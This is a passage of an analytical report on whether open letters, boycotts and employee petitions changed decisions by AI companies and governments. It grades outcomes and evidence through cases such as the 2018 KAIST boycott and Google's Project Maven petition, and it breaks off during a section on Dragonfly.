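# When open letters and public campaigns have changed the decisions of AI companies and governments

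## What counts as changing a decision, and how can it be shown?

Since 2015, researchers, employees, users and campaign groups have used open letters, petitions, boycotts and protests to try to change what AI companies and governments do. In July of that year, AI researchers at a conference in Buenos Aires released a letter, signed by thousands of their colleagues, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without human control. Over a hundred founders of AI and robotics companies sent a similar letter to the United Nations in August 2017. In 2018, almost 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's AI work for the Pentagon, and Google reportedly decided not to renew the contract. Later efforts have also targeted frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models.

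It is hard to tell what open letters and public campaigns have achieved. A company that changes course after a petition may have done so for another reason, and people use "success" to mean anything from a headline to a cancelled contract.

### Letters, petitions and campaigns

An open letter is a public statement with named or verified signatories, addressed to a company, a government or the public. Its force comes mostly from who signs it. Readers who can't judge a technical question can still see that the leading people in a field are worried, and the recipient knows this. Signing demands little of people, though, so a letter on its own is a weak threat. Some signatories therefore add a stronger one, such as a boycott.

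An employee petition is a demand signed by a company's own staff, whether internal or public. The company would have to replace the signatories if they left, and they often hear about a project before outsiders do. While the petition stays internal, managers can also give way without outsiders noticing.

A public campaign is sustained outside pressure through protests, boycotts, published audits or organised complaints. Executives can wait out a week of bad press, but it is harder to wait out people who keep returning with new evidence or keep taking their business elsewhere.

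The target is the company, body or official whose decision the campaigners want to change, and a concession is a change in that decision in the direction they demanded. Theories of why targets concede compare how much the pressure hurts them with how much conceding would, but these theories need a way to tell when a target has conceded.

### From attention to a lasting decision

Attention is the easiest thing for a campaign to win. Getting officials, executives or journalists to discuss an issue is called agenda-setting, and it can happen without anyone deciding anything. The next step is a reply, in which the target issues a statement, holds a meeting or sets up a committee but otherwise carries on as before. A decision means that the target does something different, such as ending a contract, withdrawing a product or amending a bill. A lasting decision still holds after press coverage ends.

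Sociologists draw similar distinctions for legislation. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) divides lawmaking into agenda-setting, the content of the bill, its passage and its implementation, and reports that protest has the most influence on agenda-setting. Protest therefore works best when legislators have committed themselves to the least, and the same seems to be true of pressure on companies.

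The outcome grades follow the same ladder:

- 0: no change.
- 1: a reply without change.
- 2: part of the demand met.
- 3: the demand met.

"Reversed" after a grade means that the target later undid the change.

These grades measure a result against what the campaigners asked for, so they mean little without the wording of the demand. A campaign that asks for very little can score a 3, and one that asks for a great deal can score a 0 and still have an effect. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, gives the example of the Townsend Movement in the United States in the 1930s. Its pension plan for the elderly never passed, but the Roosevelt government enacted Social Security in 1935 partly in response to the cause the movement had taken up.

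The grades also leave out being taken seriously, a kind of success that matters to many campaigners. The sociologist William Gamson measured this separately in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) explains that Gamson asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a "valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests", and whether the people it spoke for gained "new advantages". He called the outcome a full response if a group achieved both and collapse if it achieved neither. If opponents granted the advantages without accepting the group, he called it preemption, and if they accepted the group without granting any advantages, he called it co-optation.

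Later scholars used acceptance less because, according to Amenta and colleagues, democratic states generally recognise the groups that challenge them anyway. Companies have no such habit or duty, so the distinction is probably more useful for them than for parliaments. A seat on an advisory council or an invitation to speak counts as acceptance and scores 1 on the outcome scale.

### How strong is the evidence?

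The outcome grade records what happened after a campaign, and the evidence grade records how strongly the evidence suggests that the campaign caused it. Evidence is strong if internal records show or the decision-maker says that the pressure was a reason, or if a comparison group isolates its effect, as when campaigners target some companies but not similar ones. It is moderate if the timing and reporting fit and rival explanations are weaker. It is weak if the only evidence is that the change came after the campaign, such as a change in May that followed a letter in March. The two grades are independent, so an outcome graded 3 on weak evidence may not be a success for the campaign.

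The most common mistake is to credit a campaign with a change that an incident, a regulator or a slow social shift would have caused anyway. Suh cites a study of the American women's movement between 1956 and 1979 by Soule and colleagues, who tested the usual view that the movement had increased legislative support for women's issues. They found that the link was spurious, because the growing number of women in paid work had both helped the movement and improved women's position. Jack Goldstone raised a similar problem with Gamson's conclusion that a group's organisation and tactics did much to determine whether it won. Giugni reports that Goldstone reanalysed the same cases and found that success depended on broad national crises, and that organisation and tactics had no effect. Other reanalyses were closer to Gamson's conclusion. Since specialists disagree this much about 53 well-documented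 groups, confident accounts of a campaign's effect on a single AI company deserve some suspicion.

A related mistake is to credit a campaign with a decision the target had already made. Companies drop projects for ordinary reasons, such as cost or poor results, and may announce it when the news will please their critics. From outside this looks just like a concession, and usually only dated internal documents can show whether it was one.

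The parties' own accounts are limited evidence. An executive may deny that pressure had any effect, to avoid inviting more, or may claim to have listened, because listening looks good. Campaigners have reason to claim victories because they need them to keep their supporters. Suh quotes the political scientist David Meyer's warning that there is "no automatic relationship between actual and claimed or reputed achievements". A decision-maker's statement that pressure influenced a decision is therefore most convincing when it was embarrassing to make.

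Failed letters are also easier to forget, because a letter that nobody answered gives journalists little to write about and supporters no reason to bring it up again. The academic literature has a similar problem. Amenta and colleagues note that most of it consists of case studies of the largest movements, which typically find that the movement mattered but cannot establish whether movements in general do. The remedy is to record failures as carefully as successes.

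### The KAIST boycott

A short dispute shows how the grades work. On 20 February 2018, KAIST, South Korea's leading science and technology university, opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons* (Jun, 2018) reported that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would work on an AI-based command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and a way of tracking objects.

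Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, first asked KAIST privately for assurances about the centre and received none. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister on 5 March asking for clarification. On 4 April, Walsh and colleagues (2018) announced a boycott in their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its research projects until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The published list has 57 signatories from 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, though press reports at the time counted 56.

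KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within hours. Taipei Times (2018) reported that he said KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and reaffirmed that it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh said KAIST had made "two significant concessions". On 9 April the signatories called off the boycott, which Walsh described as "an overnight success" in TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* (2018).

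The boycott very probably produced the pledge. The best evidence is a comparison Walsh drew between two requests. A private request more than a month earlier had gone unanswered, while a public one with a threat attached got an answer in a day. The rival explanations look weak. A UN meeting on autonomous weapons was due the following week, which may have made KAIST keener to avoid a scandal, but that date was already fixed when the private request was made. The evidence is still moderate rather than strong. Shin said he was "saddened" by the threatened boycott, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, but he presented the pledge as a restatement of what KAIST already believed, and no internal record shows otherwise.

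The boycott may not have changed any research. If Shin was telling the truth, KAIST had never planned to do what it gave up. The claim that it had planned to rests largely on newspaper wording, some of which was exaggerated in later reports. Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported that Korean media had suggested the centre was working on "AI-equipped unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters". Jun's February article used that phrase to describe what autonomous arms in general might include. The centre's own list of tasks included a submarine navigation project but no quadcopters.

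KAIST's behaviour that week doesn't settle the question either. Park (2018) reported in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the university took the news of the opening ceremony off its website and tried to present Hanwha Systems as an "IT firm", although Hanwha's chief executive had spoken at the launch about combining AI with existing weapons systems. KAIST may have had something to hide, or its press office may just have panicked.

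A better test is to compare the centre's work before and after the letter. In its reply to the boycott, KAIST said the centre focused on the same four tasks as in February: command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and the tracking and recognition of objects. Walsh asked how anyone could keep meaningful control of a submarine that was underwater and out of contact. According to Park's report, KAIST also said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research.

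KAIST continued its defence work. Its *History of Institute for Security Convergence* lists an agreement with the South Korean navy on 23 May 2018, six weeks after the boycott ended, and an army AI centre in March 2019. The list runs to late 2021 and has no entry for the closure of the Hanwha centre. In August 2020, Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* reported a new three-year partnership between the company and KAIST's graduate school of AI. None of this breaks the pledge. Shin had promised to avoid one kind of weapon, and the signatories had not asked KAIST to leave the defence business. Walsh had said that robots were well suited to some military jobs, such as clearing mines. But the signatories had not asked for inspections or a published list of projects, so outsiders could not check whether KAIST was keeping its word.

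In June 2018 KAIST set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak on autonomous weapons at a public forum that month (Jun, 2018, *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*). *KAIST workshop on taiming AI* (UnBias, 2018) lists Walsh among the speakers on 21 June and notes that Korean journalists were there to follow up on the boycott. In Gamson's terms this is acceptance, but a weak form of it, because Walsh gave one talk at a university where a research group had been studying AI ethics since December 2016. Since the research that prompted the boycott continued, the result is closer to co-optation than to a full response.

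The grade depends on how one reads the demand. The signatories set one condition for ending the boycott, a public assurance, and they got it. Shin's promise went further than they had asked, covering the whole university and not just the Hanwha centre. That matters a little, because KAIST had signed up to a second research centre, with the arms maker LIG Nex1, on the day the first one opened. The outcome is a 3 on that reading, but a 1 if judged by the Hanwha centre's work alone. The signatories had also urged KAIST to turn to uses of AI that "improve and not harm human lives", and there is no sign that the centre changed its work in response. A 2 seems fairest, with moderate evidence that the letter led to the pledge and none that it changed the centre's work.

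## What makes companies give way to protest?

KAIST gave the boycotters a public promise within hours and kept its research centre open. The university gave up little by making the promise, while a boycott by 57 well-known researchers could have done it considerable harm. The political scientist Joseph Luders built a general theory on this kind of comparison. In *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, Luders (2010) examined what the targets of social movements stood to lose in order to explain why they give in to demands. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the movements' tactics or outside support, and their answers often contradicted each other.

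### Disruption cost and concession cost

A target faces two possible losses. Disruption cost is what it loses if the campaign continues, such as staff, customers, reputation or time. Concession cost is what it loses by doing what the campaign asks. What matters is how large decision-makers believe these costs to be, so Luders used internal documents and interviews as well as newspaper articles to find out what had weighed on them. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four kinds of target that his theory predicts:

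| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

A threatened disruption may never happen, so it helps to add a probability. In a simple version of the theory, a target concedes when

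p × D > C

where p is the chance that the disruption happens, D is what it would cost, and C is the cost of conceding.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's managers see a 10% chance that a campaign will cost the company $50 million in lost staff and customers, an expected loss of $5 million. The company should agree to a demand to publish its safety tests if doing so would cost $2 million, but it should refuse to cancel a contract worth $100 million in profit, even if the $50 million loss were certain. At a 10% chance, the campaigners would have to threaten more than $1 billion of damage to get the contract cancelled.

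The inequality assumes that conceding ends the trouble. If another group would continue anyway, the company should count only the risk that conceding would remove. It may also worry that conceding once will invite more demands, which raises C.

Companies usually have a cheaper option, too. Suppose the same company could issue a statement of principles for $0.5 million and so cut the chance of disruption from 10% to 2%. Its total expected cost would be $1.5 million, against $2 million for publishing the tests and $5 million for doing nothing. So a company may issue a statement even when granting the demand would be better for it than doing nothing. Campaigners can prevent this only by keeping up the pressure after the statement comes out.

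Turner and De Fazio tested Luders's theory on Northern Ireland in 1968, where civil rights marchers wanted fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections. In October the police baton-charged a march in Derry in front of Irish television cameras. The following month the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, announced a plan that promised fairer housing allocation and an official to handle complaints. The plan abolished companies' extra votes but didn't give every adult the vote. This looks like a vacillator's response, and it divided the movement. Moderate groups called a truce, while a student group planned another march.

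William Craig, one of O'Neill's ministers, fits the theory badly. He faced high costs whether he gave in or resisted, so he should have wavered. Instead he opposed the movement throughout, lost his cabinet post over it and went on opposing it for years. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the theory should include emotional and ideological costs as well as practical ones.

That seems right, and it probably applies to companies whose founders believe they have a mission. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any refusal can be explained by a hidden conviction. Researchers can avoid this problem by estimating both costs from what people knew before the decision.

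### What boycotts do to a company

The best statistical evidence on corporate concessions comes from *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) by Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School. King used newspaper reports of American boycotts between 1990 and 2005 to study why some targeted companies concede and others don't. Of 144 targeted companies, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*.

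King (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. Companies with falling sales were also more likely to concede. The findings on reputation and sales fit the cost theory, since a company already in trouble has more to fear from further damage.

Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports a lower share than 37%, about 25%, from a later study by King that covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies over the same years. Both studies drew on boycotts reported in newspapers. Most boycotts are never reported, so the success rate for all of them is surely lower. A quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate for a well-publicised campaign, but a very optimistic one for an open letter that gets no coverage.

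The studies also don't prove that media attention causes companies to make concessions. Reporters may give more space to serious grievances, which companies would have had more reason to address even without the coverage.

In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) distinguished market disruption, which he measured by falls in share price, from mediated disruption, or damage to a company's image through the press. Share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced, and by another 0.7% for each day of national coverage. Large, formal campaign organisations, street demonstrations and celebrity supporters all brought more coverage, but none directly affected the share price. Companies with spare resources were better at avoiding the fall.

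King and the sociologist Sarah Soule had already studied how share prices moved around 342 protests against American companies, all reported in the New York Times between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with what its past relationship to the market would predict. Over the 26 days around a protest, prices ended about 1% lower than predicted, on average. When King and Soule left out cases where other company news could have moved the price, the gap shrank to 0.4%.

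Two of their other results matter for AI campaigns. Protests about workers' or consumers' grievances hurt share prices more than protests about other issues, presumably because a company needs both groups. The number of protesters, the number of organisations involved and whether they called a boycott made no detectable difference.

Researchers disagree about whether boycotts hurt sales. King told Northwestern's IPR, in *Do Boycotts Work?*, that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue because shoppers stick to their habits and the people who join are often not customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, weren't buying much chicken before. Fortune (2017) likewise reported little evidence of significant and lasting economic costs.

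Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, argued that protests against companies lead to substantial declines in sales and profits. She cited a 4.7% fall in sales after the campaigns against sweatshops in the 1990s, and $50 million in sales that Fruit of the Loom lost in a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Bud Light's sales ran about 28% below their earlier level for three months after a controversy in 2023.

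These claims can be reconciled because Soule's examples are famous boycotts, which people remember because they hurt the companies, while King was describing the typical case. A campaign group that expects to match the Bud Light boycott is probably wrong, but an executive can't rule it out. Under the inequality, a small chance of a very large loss may be enough to win a demand that the company can meet at little expense.

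The research on reputation is also mixed. In NewsOne's account of the 2008 study, companies with strong reputations felt able to ignore boycotts, while those struggling with their image took them seriously. In the 2011 study, boycotts of the most admired companies drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies outside Fortune magazine's ranking. A good reputation seems to protect a company at first but then draw more coverage to a boycott. King advised admired companies to concede early, before the coverage built up.

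### Improving the image instead of the policy

A company worried about its reputation can try to repair it without changing the policy people are complaining about. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group considered offensive. After two months, Burger King took out newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values on television.

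McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, found that companies commonly respond to boycotts by publicizing their good works. They studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005 and counted the companies' "prosocial claims", which are public statements about work such as charity, environmental protection or support for schools. The average number of claims rose from 2.42 before a boycott to 3.37 after it.

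To check whether the rise was part of a wider trend of companies claiming to do good, McDonnell and King matched each boycotted company with one that had not been boycotted and had a similar size, reputation and record of such claims. The boycotted companies increased their claims relative to the matched ones. They didn't put out more press releases on other subjects, so the rise wasn't just part of a general increase in publicity.

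Each additional newspaper article about a boycott was associated with a 12% higher rate of prosocial claims, such as announcements about charity. This complicates King's earlier finding that media attention makes companies more likely to concede, because it also makes them more likely to try to distract from the criticism. McDonnell and King explain that prosocial claims appeal to companies because they can change the subject without admitting that their critics had a point. Companies that had made such claims before were the most likely to make more, although admired companies with a long record of good works reacted less, perhaps because they already felt safe.

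Soule distinguishes between concrete concessions, symbolic concessions and symbolic gestures. AI companies can make the symbolic kinds at little cost by publishing principles, funding outside research or appointing advisers. Such a step scores only a 1 on the outcome scale unless the campaigners asked for it.

### Exit, voice and scarce staff

Customers and employees can put pressure on a company in ways that outsiders can't. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described their two options as exit, which means resigning or buying elsewhere, and voice, which means staying and trying to change whatever is wrong.

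Leaving and complaining are each weak without the other. Managers who see sales fall or staff leave may not know why, and may blame the pay or the product. A complaint explains the problem, but managers can easily ignore it if the people complaining will clearly stay anyway. An exit threat, a credible threat by employees or customers to leave, combines the two by linking a stated grievance to a possible loss of staff or sales.

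Such a threat is risky for employees. They depend on the company for their pay and careers, so they have more to lose from a public fight than a campaign group does.

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, applied ideas of this kind to AI. He surveyed activism between 2013 and 2019 in three areas: autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and organising by employees. His examples include open letters and the one-day walkout by 20,000 Google employees and contractors over sexual harassment in November 2018. The walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration for Google's full-time workers. Belfield judged that the AI community had won "some notable successes" and offered two explanations.

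One explanation for AI researchers' influence is that they form an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and what policy should aim for. Nuclear strategists formed one that influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such experts have most influence when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. They also do better early on, before positions are fixed. Belfield thought that AI researchers met these conditions but expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject became more political.

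His other explanation is bargaining power, which depends on how much a failure to agree would hurt the employer and how well the worker could withstand it. AI specialists were very hard to replace. Newcomers with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield's paper opens with a quotation from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said that there weren't enough researchers to go around and that individual researchers therefore had "a lot of power". In the inequality, scarcity raises D, because each resignation does more harm to the company, and p, because people who can easily find another job are more likely to carry out a threat to leave.

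In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company because they feared its products might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many of them from speaking out even after they had left. Belfield also thought that companies selling to the public, such as Google, were easier to influence than companies selling to a few large clients, such as the data-analysis company Palantir.

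The claim about scarce talent is plausible, but Belfield didn't test it. He described cases, several of them successful, and showed that conditions had favoured the activists. He didn't compare companies where staff were scarce with others, or look for failed petitions by sought-after researchers. He also had ties to the community he was writing about, as an associate fellow of one of the research centres he counted among its achievements.

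He did say this leverage could weaken. Universities were training more machine-learning researchers, and a larger workforce might be less united than one whose members had met at the same small conferences for years. Estimates of the talent pool already ranged from about 22,000 people to 300,000, so it was hard to say how scarce the talent was. A company that can hand part of the work to AI systems has another way to replace people who leave, which should also weaken the leverage.

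### Friends in the right places

Protesters often put pressure on a target through someone else. In his theory of political mediation, the sociologist Edwin Amenta argues that protest works best when conditions inside government favour it, for example when sympathetic officials are in office. Modest protest may then be enough, but even a large movement may fail if powerful officials are hostile.

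O'Neill's plan of 1968 is a good example. The marchers in Derry had little direct power over his government, but they influenced the British government, which had more power over it and put pressure on him. Turner and De Fazio quote the minutes of a London meeting 18 days before the plan, at which a British minister told O'Neill's team that television coverage of Derry had created strong support in Britain for "one man – one vote".

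During the American civil rights movement, sit-ins made businesses in a Southern city more likely to desegregate. They also tended to desegregate where opposition was weak, political conditions were favourable and the protesters' community had economic leverage. In campaigns against large corporations in the 1990s and early 2000s, widespread protest helped when the target was highly visible and either the state acted in support of the campaigners or the media scrutinised the dispute closely.

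Campaigners may find allies among a company's directors, investors, large customers or regulators. Boycotts can also weaken a company's ties to politicians, who return a larger share of its campaign contributions. Fishman and Everson argue that movements can succeed through conversation with the people in power as well as through disruption. If they are right, a private meeting between researchers and an executive might achieve more than a public letter, and would leave much less evidence.

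King told Northwestern's IPR that the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much media attention it creates, not "how many people sign onto a ...". Executives can learn little from a long list of signatures about how many people will act. A short list can be more informative if it includes people the company needs.

### Do these findings apply to AI companies?

Most of this research concerns American companies that sold hamburgers, cars or clothes before 2006, so its findings may not apply to AI companies.

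Falling share prices are one reason companies give way to protest. But a privately owned AI company has no daily share price, and at a conglomerate such as Google's parent company, the effect of an AI dispute may be hard to separate from everything else that moves the stock. Investors, lenders and job applicants still read the news, though. King pointed out in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that media pressure can also hurt a company's internal culture and recruitment. For a frontier company, that damage may be a more serious threat than a falling share price.

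The constant news coverage of frontier AI companies may make protests less damaging to them. King and Soule found that companies the press had covered heavily in the previous year suffered less from protests, probably because investors already knew about their problems. Campaigns may also be weaker when there are many of them. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) noted that the six largest American newspapers mentioned only 213 boycotts between 1990 and 2007, and argued that the much larger number since then was probably overwhelming the public. King wondered whether companies might now do better to wait out a boycott.

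Competition also makes some demands on AI companies unusually hard to accept. Toyota could withdraw an offensive advertisement in 2001 without helping Ford. But a frontier company that slows its research alone may lose ground to every rival that doesn't, and its leaders may believe those rivals are less careful. Each company would lose less if all of them had to slow down, which is a reason to expect calls for a general slowdown to end up being addressed to governments.

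With those cautions, the research gives eight predictions to test against the AI cases:

1. **Cheap demands do better.** Companies will more often grant requests for a statement, a disclosure or the end of a small contract than requests that threaten a main source of income or their place in the race.
2. **Exit threats do better than signatures.** A petition from a few hundred people who might leave will achieve more than an open letter from many thousands who have no dealings with the company.
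3. **Sustained coverage helps, especially against a company already in trouble.** Campaigns will win more often when national media follow them for weeks and the company's reputation or sales have recently slipped.
4. **Companies that depend on the public give way more easily.** Those that sell mainly to governments or a few large clients will hold out longer.
5. **Staff leverage follows scarcity and unity.** Employee petitions will win more when the signatories are hard to replace and few of their colleagues disagree, and will win less as replacements become easier to find.
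6. **Costly demands backed by strong pressure produce half-measures.** Companies will offer principles, committees and partial concessions, and will be more likely to reverse them once the pressure fades.
7. **Allies matter.** Campaigns will do better when regulators, legislators, directors or large customers want the same thing.
8. **Early pressure does better than late pressure.** A company will change a plan more readily than a signed contract or a product on sale.

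## Did employee petitions change military and surveillance work before 2026?

Petitions by technology workers are a good first test of these predictions because employees, unlike most outsiders, can threaten to leave. From 2018 to 2025, staff at several American companies tried to stop their employers from selling to armies, border agencies and foreign governments. Two more disputes, over an ethics council and a researcher's departure, concerned how Google ran its AI work.

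| Campaign | What staff wanted | Staff signatures | Outcome | Evidence that staff caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel a drone-imagery contract and ban "warfare technology" | Over 4,000 | 2, reversed | Strong |
| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | Cancel a censored search engine for China | Hundreds | 3 | Moderate |
| Microsoft, immigration, 2018 | Cancel a contract with the deportation agency | Over 100 at first | 1 | Moderate |
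| Amazon, immigration, 2018 | Stop serving the agency's suppliers | About 450 | 0 | None needed |
| Salesforce, immigration, 2018 | Re-examine a contract with the border agency | Over 650 | 1 | Strong |
| Clarifai, Project Maven, 2019 | Explain the work and adopt ethical limits | A small group | 1 | Moderate |
| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | Cancel an army headset contract | Over 100 | 0 | None needed |
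| Google, ethics council, 2019 | Remove one member | About 2,500 | 3 | Moderate |
| Google, Timnit Gebru, 2020 | Explain her departure and protect research freedom | About 2,700 | 1 | Strong |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2021–2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Under 100 in 2021 | 0 | None needed |
| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024–2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Over 1,000 | 2 | Weak |

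A company that only defended its decision scores 0, because almost any company can issue a public defense. Staff won at least part of their demand in four of the eleven cases (36%), close to the 37% King found for boycotts. But these are all famous disputes, and the sample leaves out petitions that never leaked.

### Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in April 2017, uses AI to find objects of interest in drone footage. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google joined in September 2017, and its software labelled objects so that Air Force analysts could find targets faster. A Google spokesperson said the software "flags images for human review" and was for "non-offensive uses only", as Gray (2018) reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*.

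Google kept its military drone AI work quiet until journalists broke the story in March 2018. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes an internal discussion from September 2017 about whether to announce the contract. It ran through another company, ECS Federal, and its terms barred press releases without mutual consent. Fei-Fei Li, head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, from the defence sales team, wanted to announce it because she thought the news would "eventually get out" anyway.

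Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff the contract was "only" for $9 million, but Black wrote in an email that Google's share was $15 million over 18 months and that spending was budgeted to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, though Black's wording could also mean the Pentagon's budget for the whole programme. Either way, Google hoped for more than the first contract. The Pentagon was speeding up the security certification of Google's cloud, which Black called "priceless", and Maven was tied to a bid for a cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

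Google staff petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Over 3,000 people had signed by April 2018 and more than 4,000 by June. Google replied that most had signed before it could explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

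On 1 June, Greene told her division that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. A week later Google published AI principles, in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

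The petitioners got less than they had asked for, so the outcome rates a 2. Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it, and its new principles banned weapons, which is narrower than a ban on warfare technology. Google described Maven as non-offensive, so the principles might well have permitted the contract that led to them.

There is strong evidence that pressure caused Google's decision not to renew its Maven contract. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes a Gizmodo report that Greene, the executive who had pushed for the deal, told staff Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that she also said it had always been an 18-month contract, implying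 that it had run its course. But the leaked emails show that Google had expected the work to grow.

It is harder to separate the influence of the staff from that of the press. Google executives discussed the risk of bad publicity in September 2017, soon after the company signed the deal, and the work went ahead anyway, though they may have hoped it would stay secret. The staff revolt was a new factor, but much of the press coverage was about that revolt.

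The petition may have worked because Google had little to lose. The contract was worth $15 million over 18 months, while Google's parent company took in about $137 billion in 2018. Future contracts were worth far more, but Google didn't have them yet.

Clarifai, a small New York company, was also a Maven contractor. In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, an employee, wrote to its chief executive on behalf of a group of colleagues, asking whether their work would go into weapons and proposing ethical commitments. Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, reported that he told staff Clarifai would probably provide technology for autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan quit the next day. Clarifai had no famous consumer brand to protect, and a handful of employees could do it less damage than 4,000 could do to Google.

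### What became of the Maven decision

The Pentagon found other suppliers. In March 2019 a Google executive, Kent Walker, told staff that another technology company was taking over the work and would run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, according to an email obtained by The Intercept (2019). Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, says the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020.

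Microsoft began Maven work worth $30 million in 2019 and Amazon began work worth $20 million in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Palantir built the programme's main software platform. Its contract ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, and American forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher, points out in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that Maven covered much more than drone video and that public records don't show what Microsoft and Amazon went on doing. It is therefore too simple to say that Palantir took over Google's job.

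The protest may have slowed Maven. One member of the Maven team claimed that Google's resistance delayed the project, and that without the delay, better AI would have spotted the ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 and prevented their deaths. He was defending his own project, and nobody can check whether the software would have detected them. Kraus calls the protest a major setback but doubts that it changed the direction of military AI. The petitioners had asked Google to get out of the business, not the Pentagon to end the programme, so Maven's survival doesn't mean the petition failed, though it should disappoint anyone who signed in the hope of fewer drone strikes.

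Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, until February 2025, when the company replaced its 2018 principles with three broad commitments to innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had removed the wording on weapons and surveillance. In *Responsible AI*, Google explained the change by citing a global competition for AI leadership and its belief that democracies should lead. It said it would weigh whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google can therefore decide case by case on work that the 2018 principles had ruled out.

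Only the embarrassment of dropping the pledge had held Google to it, and by 2025 that embarrassment was small. Staff had also become less able to object. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said that Google learned from the episode to crack down on internal communication. She said that it closed many mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened employees' position. Belfield's argument about scarce talent therefore had less force than in 2018, even before Google's classified deal with the Pentagon in 2026.

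### Dragonfly and the ethics council

In August 2018 the press revealed that Google was secretly developing Dragonfly, a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* (Meyer, 2018) reports that as many as 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. In October Pichai told senators that the search engine could bring "broad benefits". On 27 November hundreds of staff publicly asked Google to cancel it, the same day Amnesty International held protests around the world. Members of Congress questioned Pichai about it on 11 December.

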